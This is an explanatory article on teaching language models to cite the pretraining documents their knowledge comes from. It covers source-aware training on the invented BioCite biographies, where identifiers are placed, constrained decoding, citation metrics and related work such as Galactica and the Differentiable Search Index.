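# Training language models to cite the pretraining documents behind their knowledge

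## What it means for a model to cite its own training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns most of its facts during pretraining, a long first phase in which developers train it on web pages, books, encyclopedias and scientific papers. Readers often want to know where a model's answer came from. A model that cites its own training data answers from what it retained in pretraining, then names a document from the training collection as the source, without a search engine or any document in its input. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, call this intrinsic source citation, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, call it internal citation. A plainer name is "citation from memory". Off-the-shelf models are bad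 at it, in large part because of how pretraining works.

### How pretraining keeps facts and loses sources

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into a prediction. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure nudges the weights so that the token that really did come next would have scored higher. For a collection of documents $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$, pretraining looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

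$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(x^{(i)}; \theta)$$

where $P(x;\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to a whole document, meaning the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it.

Suppose one document contains the sentence "The Ambrey lighthouse was first lit in 1874" (the lighthouse is invented). Training on it makes "1874" more probable after those words. If the fact appears in enough different wordings, "1874" also becomes the probable answer to a question about when the lighthouse was first lit. Khalifa and colleagues stress that this variety matters, because models trained on a fact in only one form often fail to produce it in answer to a question. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can state from its weights (its parameters) alone. The alternative is non-parametric memory, which *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) describes as an external store that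 the system consults while it answers.

Whether a model's weights hold usable facts was once an open question. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits the first systematic analysis to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which tested BERT and other early models without extra training. On a set of facts called Google-RE, the largest BERT model ranked the right answer first 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for a conventional system that extracts relations from text. BERT's score is low in absolute terms, but it had no documents to look up answers in.

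The formula above has no term for the source. A document's title, author or web address enters the calculation only if it appears in the text, where it counts as more tokens to predict. If two documents contain the same sentence about the lighthouse, both change the weights in much the same direction, and the finished model keeps no record of which document caused which change. Some links survive by accident. Huang and colleagues found that models could often name the right Wikipedia article without any special training. They attributed this to memorised titles and to the fact that a Wikipedia title is usually the subject of the question.

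A different architecture can slightly narrow down which documents a piece of knowledge came from. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) adds a large bank of extra parameters to the model and fetches only a relevant slice of the bank for each document, so each slice learns mainly from documents on related subjects. This links knowledge to a group of such documents, which is still far from identifying a single one. The design is meant to help the model remember rare facts and does not involve citation.

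In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and two colleagues at Google (2021) wrote that language models learn assertions from their training text but "fail to learn associations between terms and individual documents". They proposed replacing the search index with "corpus models", which would accept and produce document names as readily as words. Asked about the benefits and risks of red wine, such a model would write a coherent answer with references to documents in its own training collection. It could write and cite in one process, or add the citations in a separate step afterward. The researchers thought the single process would be harder to build but would probably work better, because separate steps might produce an answer and references that do not fit together. The paper was a research proposal with no experiments, and it left open how to train such a model.

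### Three ways to attach a source to an answer

Most systems that show sources look them up before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component fetches passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The citations lead to real documents, but Khalifa and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the model used them. It may have answered from its weights and then cited a retrieved passage.

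A system can also write first and search afterwards, as RARR does. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes RARR's steps. Google's PaLM model answers the question, and Google Search returns five web pages. The system picks out four-sentence snippets from those pages, and PaLM, with a different prompt, checks whether a snippet gives the same answer. The cited page played no part in writing the answer, because the system found it only later, so the citation works as a check on the answer.

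To cite from memory, a model must already have learned which document names go with which facts. It then produces both the answer and the name from its weights, without a search. Source-aware training, the method of Khalifa and colleagues, is one way to teach a model this link. In generative retrieval, a model also produces document names from its weights, but the system uses the name to fetch the document, and a separate model then reads the document and answers. Huang and colleagues therefore class generative retrieval with the systems that look things up.

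Most research on citation has models look up outside documents rather than rely on their weights. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, searched the literature in February 2025 and found 134 relevant papers. They counted 126 approaches that use outside documents and 25 that rely on the weights (some papers use more than one approach). Of those 25, 72% mainly measured how existing models behave, so only a handful tried to build a model that cites better.

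Retrieval works, and training a model to cite its own training data is harder, but the trained model can process much less text per question. Huang and colleagues estimate that a standard retrieval method needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question as their closed-book model, which answers without retrieved documents or web search. The closed-book model needs extra training, but only once. It can also cite when the device is offline or the operator has switched web access off. Search also sometimes returns poor results. When Huang and colleagues swapped in documents from a weaker search method, the model that answered and cited from its weights did better than the one that depended on the documents.

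The more ambitious reason is that a citation generated from the same weights as the answer could, in principle, show what the model learned from, whereas retrieval shows what a search engine found. This would help with copyright disputes, privacy complaints and tracing an error back to the page that introduced it. Khalifa and colleagues call citations of this kind "arguably more faithful" than retrieved ones, but whether the benefit is real depends on what counts as a correct citation, which can be defined in more than one way.

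### Existence, support and origin

A citation can pass or fail three separate tests.

- **Existence.** Is there such a document? A citation that fails this test is a fabricated reference.
- **Support.** Does the document state the answer, or entail it? A citation to a real document that does not is a misattribution.
- **Origin.** Did the model learn the answer from that document?

The lighthouse example shows that a citation can pass some of the tests and fail another. Suppose the training collection contains two documents that give the date. *Salt and Paraffin*, a long family memoir on a personal website, describes the first lighting many times in different words. *Lighthouses of the Northern Coast*, a register, lists 1874 in one row of one table. A user asks when the Ambrey lighthouse was first lit, and the model answers 1874 and cites the register. The register exists and supports the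 answer. But when developers retrain the model without the register, it still answers 1874, and when they retrain it without the memoir, it answers 1902. The date therefore came from the memoir, although the register's title fits the question better.

The citation is still useful to someone who only wants to check the date, and the register may even be the better authority. But it would lead to the wrong document for anyone who wants to credit the author whose work the model drew on, or to find and remove the page that caused a mistake.

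Worledge and colleagues call support "corroborative" attribution and origin "contributive" attribution, and observe that two research communities had been using "attribution" for both. Under their definitions, support depends only on the claim and the document, so a supporting document need not have been in any model's training data. Origin also depends on the model, because it concerns what that model would have done if the document had been missing from its training. Two models that give the same answer therefore have the same supporting documents, even though they can have learned the answer from different places.

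Tests of whether a document supports an answer also vary in strictness. Worledge and colleagues use the question "What is the diameter of the moon?", with the answer 3,475 kilometers. An exact-match test accepts only a document that contains those words. A paraphrase test also accepts a rewording with the same meaning. An entailment test accepts any document from which the answer follows, such as a page that gives the moon's radius as 1,737.5 kilometers.

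The tests for existence, support and origin differ a lot in difficulty. A reader can usually confirm that a cited document exists by searching a library catalogue or the web, and can check whether it supports the claim by reading it. Testing whether the model's knowledge came from that document requires access to the training data and, strictly, a second model trained without the document. Almost nobody outside a developer can arrange this, and training the second model is expensive even for a developer.

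### Identifiers and constrained decoding

To cite a training document, a model needs a document identifier, which is a string that stands for that document, such as a title, a code or a web address. Metzler and colleagues considered giving every document its own new token, but noted that the model's output layer would grow with the collection. Later work mostly uses identifiers made of several tokens. *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval* (2026), a generative-retrieval study, tests two schemes. One joins words from the title to parts of the web address. The other uses a string of 32 code tokens that is computed from the document's content and that a person could not read. Huang and colleagues use plain titles, which their models memorised far better than number codes.

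Without constraints, a model can generate a title that belongs to no document. Constrained decoding prevents this by restricting the model to tokens in a prefix tree, which stores all valid identifiers and lists the tokens that can follow each partial one. If a collection contains only *Lighthouses of the Northern Coast*, *Lighthouses of the Southern Isles* and *Salt and Paraffin*, the tree permits only "Northern" or "Southern" after "Lighthouses of the". Even if the model gives "Western" the highest probability, the system discards it and chooses between the other two. In practice, the system usually runs a beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial identifiers at each step and produces a ranked list of complete ones.

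Every identifier the model outputs is therefore on the list, so it cannot fabricate a reference, but it can still cite the wrong document. If the model would otherwise have generated the non-existent title *Lighthouses of the Western Approaches*, the constraint makes it produce one of the real titles instead, whether or not that document mentions Ambrey. This error is harder to detect, because a reader who spots an invented title knows something is wrong, but somebody has to read a real document to find out that it does not support the claim.

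A trained model can answer correctly while citing an irrelevant document. Huang and colleagues restricted their models to citing known titles and inspected the output by hand. When asked why online communities crumble as they gain popularity, one model repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada. Its answer received full marks for correctness and a citation score of zero.

Here, saying that a cited title "exists" means only that it belongs to a document in the training collection. Many of the web pages that Huang and colleagues used had poor titles or none, so they had a language model write new ones. A reader who typed one of these new titles into a search engine might find nothing. The method also requires control over the model's output step, so Huang and colleagues could not apply it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which could still make up titles.

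### Scoring citations

When a test question has one known correct document, the "gold" document, researchers often report Hits@k, the share of questions for which the gold identifier is among the model's k highest-ranked identifiers. Suppose the gold identifier ranks first for three of ten questions, second to tenth for four, and outside the top ten for the other three. Then Hits@1 is 30% and Hits@10 is 70%. Only Hits@1 resembles a user's experience, since a user normally sees the top choice. Khalifa and colleagues compute the score only over questions that the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model cites the gold document when its answer is right, not how often it gets both right.

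Longer answers make several claims and may cite several documents for each. Citation precision is the share of citations that are right, and citation recall is the share of claims that receive adequate support. Here is an invented answer about the lighthouse:

| Claim | Citations given | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| First lit in 1874 | 2 | 1 |
| Built of granite | 1 | 1 |
| Automated in 1983 | 2 | 0 |
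| Closed to visitors | 0 | 0 |

Two of the answer's five citations are right, so precision is 40%. Two of its four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Neither number means much alone, because a model can raise its precision by citing only when the match is easy, and its recall by citing many documents for every claim.

Huang and colleagues define precision and recall differently for short and long answers. For a long answer, a second model judges whether a cited document entails the claim. For a short answer with one gold document, precision is the fraction of citations that match that document, and recall is 1 if it is cited and 0 otherwise. Matching against a gold document is stricter than testing for support, and it sometimes unfairly penalizes a valid citation. When they had GPT-4.1 check the output of one of their better models, 7% of the examples cited a document that supported the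 answer but was not the gold one. Another 6.2% paired a correct citation with a wrong answer.

None of these scores directly measures where the model learned a fact. Khalifa and colleagues come close by using invented biographies in which each fact appears in exactly one document, so a document that supports the answer is also the only place the model could have read it. In ordinary web text, the same fact may appear on hundreds of pages, so a high support score doesn't show where the model learned it.

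## Early experiments that attached source labels to training text

Developers can supply the source information that pretraining leaves out by adding each document's source to the training text. Researchers did this for several years before Khalifa and colleagues tried to make a model cite its pretraining documents. Some wanted to control a model's style, while others wanted to replace the search engine or train models on less data. Models made good use of the source labels, but none of these experiments tested whether a model could name the document it had learned a particular fact from.

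### Working backwards from a text to its source

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 GB of text. Every training sequence began with a "control code", a label for the collection the text came from. Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books and Amazon reviews each had their own code, as did many sections of the discussion site Reddit. The codes were mainly meant to let users choose a style. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a gory story under the horror code and a satisfied customer's comments under the reviews code.

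A model trained this way has learned $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text $x$ given a code $c$. Finding a source requires the reverse, $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of each code given the text. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\,p(c')}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the prior, the probability of source $c$ before the text is considered. The denominator is the same for every source, so the products $p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$ are enough to rank the sources.

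Suppose a model has only two source codes, one for an encyclopedia and one for a travel forum, and gives the sentence "The Ambrey lighthouse was first lit in 1874" a probability of $8 \times 10^{-12}$ under the encyclopedia code and $2 \times 10^{-12}$ under the forum code. (Both numbers are tiny because any particular sentence is very improbable, but only their ratio matters.) If both sources have a prior of 0.5, the encyclopedia gets 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. If the prior instead reflects training text that was 90% forum posts, the encyclopedia gets 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the forum gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the encyclopedia's share drops to 31% just because the forum is bigger. Keskar and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the real proportions of their training data, so they gave every source the same prior.

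The paper gives nine examples of the method's rankings but no accuracy score. Some of the rankings look sensible. For a complaint about a landlord suing over unpaid rent, the top source was Reddit's legal advice section, and for the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet it was Project Gutenberg. Others show that the method is fragile: the top source for "Global warming is a lie" was a Reddit section for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended with a full stop, and one for simple explanations when it didn't. Every token contributes to a text's probability, so a punctuation mark that is more common in one source than another can change the order.

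The larger problem is that the calculation identifies the kind of text a sentence resembles. If changing the date in the lighthouse sentence to 1902 made it a hundred times less probable under both codes, the encyclopedia would still get 80%, even though it may never have contained the false date. Keskar and colleagues similarly found that their method often attributed contradictory statements to the same sources, because people who disagree tend to do so in the same places. They warned against reading the ranking as a measure of truth.

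The codes were also very broad. "Wikipedia" covers millions of articles, so a reader who knows that a claim resembles Wikipedia still can't tell which article to open. In principle each document could have its own code, but the calculation runs the model once for every candidate source, which would be slow for a collection of millions. Having the model generate the identifier itself would take much less computation.

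### Training a model to generate the source

*Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to replace the search index with a model. The team included Tay and Metzler, two of the Google researchers who had proposed the idea. They trained pretrained T5 models on two tasks at once. In the indexing task, the model received the first 32 tokens of a Wikipedia article and had to output the article's identifier. In the retrieval task, it received a question from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and had to output the identifier of an article that answers it. After training, the model needed only a question to output an identifier.

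The team tried several kinds of identifier, and the kind that worked best on their largest collection was based on the articles' content. An algorithm sorted the articles into ten clusters by meaning, then kept splitting any cluster of more than 100 articles into ten smaller ones. Each article's identifier was a string of digits recording its path through the clusters, so articles on similar subjects had identifiers that began with the same digits.

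On that collection of 228,000 articles, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, ranked the right article first for 40.4% of questions. A conventional neural search system built from the same T5 model did so for 24.3%, and BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, did so for 11.6%. Going from the smallest T5 model to the largest raised the new method's score by 13 points and the conventional system's by only about 4.

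How well the method works on larger collections is less clear. The best score was 48.5% with 10,000 articles, 27.5% with 86,000 and 40.4% with 228,000. These figures don't isolate the effect of collection size, because the largest set also had more training questions per article and its test questions were chosen differently. Tay and colleagues left bigger collections to future work, and even their largest was far smaller than the web.

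Two of their side experiments matter for citation. The first reversed the indexing task, so that the model received an identifier and had to produce the article's text. In this comparison, a model trained from text to identifier found the right article for about 13% of questions. A model trained only from identifier to text scored 0%, so practice in that direction gave it no usable ability in the other. Later work on citation also examined where to place the identifier in a document. The second experiment removed the training questions and kept only the indexing task. With the cluster-based identifiers, the 11-billion-parameter model's score on the largest collection fell from 40.4% to 13.9%, so most of its success depended on training with questions paired with identifiers.

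The Differentiable Search Index finds an article but does not answer the question. Its indexing task also covered only the opening words of each article, which usually give the subject. A model can do well by matching the subject of a question to the subject of an article, without having learned the answer from that article.

Scientific papers offer a different training signal because they already have citations next to their claims. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained a family of models at Meta on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text, including 48 million papers. They replaced each citation in the text with the cited paper's title and first author's surname, between two special markers. The models learned to predict these citations like any other tokens. To get a citation, a user writes a sentence, adds the opening marker and lets the model continue.

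The team considered alphanumeric codes instead of titles. Titles gave more accurate citations, but smaller models were more likely to invent them.

Taylor and colleagues tested three kinds of citation. In two of the tests, the model had to name the paper that introduced a concept. One test covered 644 machine-learning methods and datasets, and the other covered 110 concepts from other fields. In the third and hardest test, the model read a passage from a paper outside the training set and had to supply the reference that the paper cited there.

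| System | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts | References in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Neural search, tuned for the task | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

The largest model beat both search systems by a wide margin, and accuracy rose with model size on every test. The percentages are dated, since the models are from 2022, but the comparison shows that a model can learn a very large number of links between concepts and titles from ordinary next-word training.

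Galactica also cited popular papers too often. Taylor and colleagues counted how often each paper was cited in the training collection, then compared the counts for the papers the model predicted with those for the correct papers. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the correct papers had at most 50 citations but only 25% of the predicted papers did, the gap at that point would be 15 percentage points. The distance shrank as the models grew, but some bias remained at 120 billion parameters, and the researchers thought the model would need additional components before use in a product.

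CTRL's control codes give the source of the text that follows them, whereas the labels in Galactica's training text are scientific citations, which point from one document to another. Galactica could learn which paper introduced the neural network ResNet from the many later papers that cite it, even if the original paper was missing from the training collection. Galactica therefore predicts what a scientist would cite. That is often what a user wants, but a correct prediction is weak evidence about which document the model learned from.

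Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) came closer to a system that answers a question and cites its source from memory in *Attributed Question Answering*. They fine-tuned PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to produce a short answer followed by the web address of a Wikipedia article. The training examples combined Natural Questions with questions that another model had generated from Wikipedia sentences. They then used BM25 to select one paragraph from the cited article, because a whole article is a lot to check. For each of 1,000 test questions, five human raters judged by majority vote whether the paragraph fully supported the answer.

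The team compared this system with several that used search to find the evidence:

| System | Answer matches the reference answer | Paragraph supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, then answer from the passage (3 billion parameters) | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| PaLM answers, then neural search finds a passage | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| PaLM answers with few examples, then BM25 finds a passage | 39.5% | 48.6% |
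| PaLM generates the answer and the web address | 50.1% | 46.0% |

PaLM with a generated address had the highest share of matching answers and the lowest share of supported ones. A model with 3 billion parameters and a good search engine scored almost 20 percentage points higher on support. PaLM evidently could answer many questions for which it could not point to good evidence.

The comparison is a little unfair to PaLM because the support score combines two kinds of error. Sometimes the model generated the wrong address, and sometimes the address may have been right but BM25 picked the wrong paragraph. The matching-answer score also marks correct answers wrong if they are worded differently from the reference answer. Still, the result gave developers little reason to abandon search, because letting PaLM answer first and then running a simple BM25 search produced about the same level of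 support with only 64 example questions and no fine-tuning.

### Labels that help a model learn

Source labels can also make pretraining more efficient, even if the model never cites its sources. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the domain name of each web page, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the names out for the last 10%, a "cooldown" phase that taught the model to work without them. Without this phase, the model averaged 50.3% across ten standard tests given without labels, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining and 56.7% for the method with a cooldown.

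Ordinary pretraining needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, while the labelled version needed 160 billion, a third fewer. These results are for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The team had the budget for only one training run per experiment, but they also found gains with three other model sizes and two other collections of web text.

The finished model still responded to labels, which shows that it had learned to associate web addresses with kinds of text. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the input, it scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website in front of the question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses could also help.

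During training, Gao and colleagues ignored the model's errors on the source's address and corrected only its predictions of the document. The model therefore learned to use a source it was given but got no practice at citing one. This resembles training from identifier to text, the direction that scored 0% in the search-index experiment.

The labels did not need to identify a source in readable form. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score was again 56.7%. With short descriptions of each document's topic, written by another model, it was 56.6%. The researchers concluded that labels mainly serve to group related documents. The model may learn which groups are most useful and give them more weight, but the researchers had not established the mechanism.

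Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had found evidence for that explanation in a more artificial setting. They trained models on data that was one-eighth invented biographies and seven-eighths junk text, and measured how much biographical knowledge each model stored relative to its size. The junk sharply reduced this amount unless training went on for much longer. Adding the same special token to every biography recovered part of the loss. With the token, a model trained on each biography 300 times amid the junk stored about as much as one trained on each biography 100 times without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and argued that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. But all the biographies shared one token, so it could not identify which biography a fact came from.

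In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) raise the related possibility that a model comes to rely more on text from sources that have proved reliable. "Trust" here means how readily the model learns from a text. A model could acquire this tendency without being able to report the source afterward.

Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tests them on artificial text generated from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. This let the researchers control each document's hidden properties and how much the label revealed about them. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties from a short prompt, and about as good as models trained without labels when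 the prompt was longer. A plausible reason is that a model given the label in training has less need to infer the same information from the text. This is worrying for citation, because the model has to identify the source from a user's question, which is usually short and has no label.

To test whether a model can name the source of a fact, researchers need labels that identify individual documents, and they must know which training documents contain the fact. CTRL's codes and the special token on the biographies do not identify individual documents. The Wikipedia addresses that PaLM generated come closer to doing so, but they do not meet the second requirement, because PaLM could have learned the answers from other web pages.

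## Teaching a model document identifiers: experiments on invented biographies

Khalifa and colleagues met both requirements by inventing the facts. They built BioCite, a collection of 100,000 short documents about fictional people, in which each fact appears in exactly one document. They used it for the first test of source-aware training, which teaches a model to link identifiers to documents and then to cite them. Huang and colleagues have since tried the approach on real documents, but the effect of each training choice is easier to see in BioCite because Khalifa and colleagues controlled everything in it.

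### The documents and their identifiers

BioCite has six kinds of facts about people: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and current city. To make a document, a program picks two to four people at random and takes one or more facts about each. Every sentence gives the person's full name, so it makes sense on its own. The average document has about four sentences and 57 tokens, and the collection contains 408,000 facts.

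Here is an invented document in the same format:

> Nora Whitlock studied Geology. Nora Whitlock lives in Tampa. Tomas Arden works at Apple.

Its identifier would be "ard-whi", the first three letters of each surname, joined in random order. Khalifa and colleagues wanted identifiers that were related to the content but did not give away the answer. Many of the invented people share a surname, and the facts about one person are usually spread across several documents, so someone who knows only that a question concerns Nora Whitlock can't work out the right identifier.

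### Two stages of training

The researchers started with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. The first stage was continual pretraining, which means more next-token training on a chosen set of documents. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(\hat{x}^{(i)}; \theta)$$

where $\hat{x}^{(i)}$ is document $i$ with its identifier inserted. Only the hat distinguishes this from the formula for ordinary pretraining. TinyLlama went through the collection ten times.

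The second stage was instruction tuning, in which a model practises on example requests paired with good responses. Each example had a prompt $z$, an answer $r$ and the identifier $c$ of the document that contains the answer. This stage maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log \left[ P(r^{(i)} \mid z^{(i)}; \theta)\, P(c^{(i)} \mid r^{(i)}, z^{(i)}; \theta) \right]$$

The first factor rewards the model for answering correctly, and the second for naming the right document given the question and the answer.

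The first stage trained the model on all 100,000 documents, but the second stage used questions about only half of them. The main test used 20,000 questions about the other half, which the model had seen with their identifiers but had never been trained to cite. Real developers would face the same situation, since they could not realistically write training questions for every document in a pretraining collection. The test is easier than real use in one respect, because its questions follow the same six templates as the training questions.

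At test time, the model wrote its answer, and the system then added a marker that starts an identifier. Constrained decoding allowed the model to continue only with identifiers in the collection. The model therefore cited a document after every answer, even if it had not learned which document the fact came from.

### Where the identifier goes

Khalifa and colleagues compared four versions of the training text. Applied to the invented document, they look like this:

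| Placement | Training text |
|---|---|
| None | Nora Whitlock studied Geology. Nora Whitlock lives in Tampa. Tomas Arden works at Apple. |
| Beginning | **ard-whi** Nora Whitlock studied Geology. Nora Whitlock lives in Tampa. Tomas Arden works at Apple. |
| End | Nora Whitlock studied Geology. Nora Whitlock lives in Tampa. Tomas Arden works at Apple. **ard-whi** |
| After every sentence | Nora Whitlock studied Geology. **ard-whi** Nora Whitlock lives in Tampa. **ard-whi** Tomas Arden works at Apple. **ard-whi** |

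Before any of these could work, the researchers had to fix a problem with how training documents are combined. Developers usually pack several short documents into one long sequence to keep the hardware busy. When a language model predicts the next token, it uses a mechanism called attention, which by default can draw on everything earlier in the sequence. If a document about two other people came just before the Whitlock document, the model would learn to predict "ard-whi" partly from those other people. Early experiments showed that this severely hurt citation, so the researchers changed the attention rules to let an identifier's tokens draw only on the document they belonged to.

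When a document's identifier appeared after every sentence, the model learned to cite documents it had never practised citing. Placing the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of the document, gave much worse results.

The model trained with repeated identifiers answered 88.8% of the withheld questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for the model trained without identifiers. Khalifa and colleagues guess that learning the sources ties the model more closely to its training text, but they did not test this explanation. Putting the identifier at the beginning reduced answer accuracy. They suspect that the model learned to recall facts after seeing an identifier, which a user's question doesn't include.

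The failure of the end placement is more surprising, because the identifier comes after the facts, just as a citation comes after an answer. The trouble is how much text comes before it. In training, the model learns

$$P(\text{ard-whi} \mid \text{all three sentences})$$

but a question about where Nora Whitlock lives requires

$$P(\text{ard-whi} \mid \text{the question, "Tampa"})$$

A model can become good at identifying a document from its full text without becoming any good at identifying it from part of the text. Huang and colleagues later measured this gap in a model trained with identifiers at the end of documents. The model named the right document 27.0% of the time when it saw the full text and 5.8% of the time when it saw only part of it.

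### Memorised text and usable facts

Ordinary facts have the same problem. BioCite's biographies follow a design that Allen-Zhu and Li used in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* to find out when a model can answer questions about text it has memorised. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of those people and tested them on questions about the other half.

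When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time given the preceding text. But they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the test half. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and a different order of sentences, accuracy on these questions rose to 96.6%.

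To see what had changed inside the models, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. If the model had linked an employer to a person's name, a classifier should be able to predict the employer right after that name. In the models trained on one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy for employers was about 2% until just before the employer was named, when it rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person with this birthday, this birth city and this degree works at Meta", so the person's name in a question was not enough for it to recall the employer. In the models trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers predicted all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

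The results for the birth date fit this account. It always came directly after the name in the single biographies, and the models answered 33% of the questions about it, far more than for the other facts. An identifier at the end of a document, by contrast, comes after everything else, so the model can associate it with the whole sequence of sentences without associating it with any single sentence.

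Khalifa and colleagues think that an identifier at the beginning, too, becomes linked to the whole document, but the link probably also runs in the wrong direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" usually can't produce A when given B. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, each worded in 30 ways. Some facts always gave the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others gave the name first.

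| Order in training | Accuracy when the question follows that order | Accuracy when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

For the facts that had the name first, the researchers also checked whether the model had learned a weaker version of the reverse link, and found no sign of one. Given the description, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Paraphrases had helped a lot in the biography experiments, but they didn't help here because every paraphrase kept the original order. Adding other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help either.

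Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid answering some questions about private individuals.

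With "ard-whi" at the beginning, the model practises going from the identifier to the facts, but citing requires the reverse. This is consistent with the search-index experiment of Tay and colleagues, where training from identifier to text gave a retrieval score of zero. Repeating the identifier after every sentence puts facts on both sides of most copies of it, so the model practises both directions.

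The reversal curse depends partly on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns only by predicting the next token, with GLM, which also learns by filling in gaps in a text. After training on facts that gave the name first, GLM could supply the name from the description about 80% of the time, while Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions but doubled the number of training tokens. For citation, a developer can train the model to go from fact to identifier with less compute by putting the identifier after the fact.

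### Reciting the document before citing it

Repeating the identifier added about 80 tokens of training text, apparently per document, when the average document has only 57. It also made the model worse at ordinary English, which Khalifa and colleagues measured by perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose in every version of the experiment, even the one without identifiers, because BioCite's text is so repetitive and unnatural. It rose most when the identifier came after every sentence, but a single identifier at the beginning also raised it a lot, so the number of copies is not the only factor.

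The researchers therefore tried a variant that puts the identifier only at the end of the document but uses instruction tuning to teach the model to answer, recite the rest of the document from memory, and then give the identifier. Asked where Nora Whitlock lives, it would write "Tampa", continue with "Tomas Arden works at Apple", and finish with "ard-whi". The recitation recreates much of the context in which the model learned the identifier.

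This variant could cite withheld documents reasonably well, and it raised perplexity less than repeating the identifier did. Khalifa and colleagues considered it the best compromise between citation and general quality. However, the model has to write extra text for every answer, which takes more time and compute. Recitation may also benefit from BioCite's identifier format. Writing Arden's name gives the model the missing half of "ard-whi", but it would not reveal an identifier unrelated to the text.

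### Shuffled documents and longer documents

All of these results depended on data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training text. Khalifa and colleagues included three versions of each document with the sentences in different orders, which increased the collection from 5.7 million tokens to 17.1 million, before counting repeated identifiers. A single identifier at the end of each document still did not work. Shuffling changes which fact comes last, but the model still processes the whole document before it predicts the identifier.

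They compared this document-level augmentation with a fact-level kind, which copies each fact into several randomly chosen documents. Shuffling whole documents improved both the answers and the citations, but copying facts improved only the answers.

The difference makes sense because copying the fact about Tampa into other documents gives the model more practice at recalling where Nora Whitlock lives, but pairs each copy with a different identifier. Shuffling keeps the fact with "ard-whi" and changes only the text around it. The comparison may be slightly unfair to fact-level augmentation, though, because a fact that appears in several documents has several correct citations, and a score that accepts only one gold identifier will count the others as errors.

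Shuffling matters even when the identifier follows every sentence, probably because the model has to recall "ard-whi" from a fact only after the first sentence. After the second and third, it can copy the identifier it has just seen. Without shuffling, the same fact would always come first, and the model would get little practice recalling the identifier from the others.

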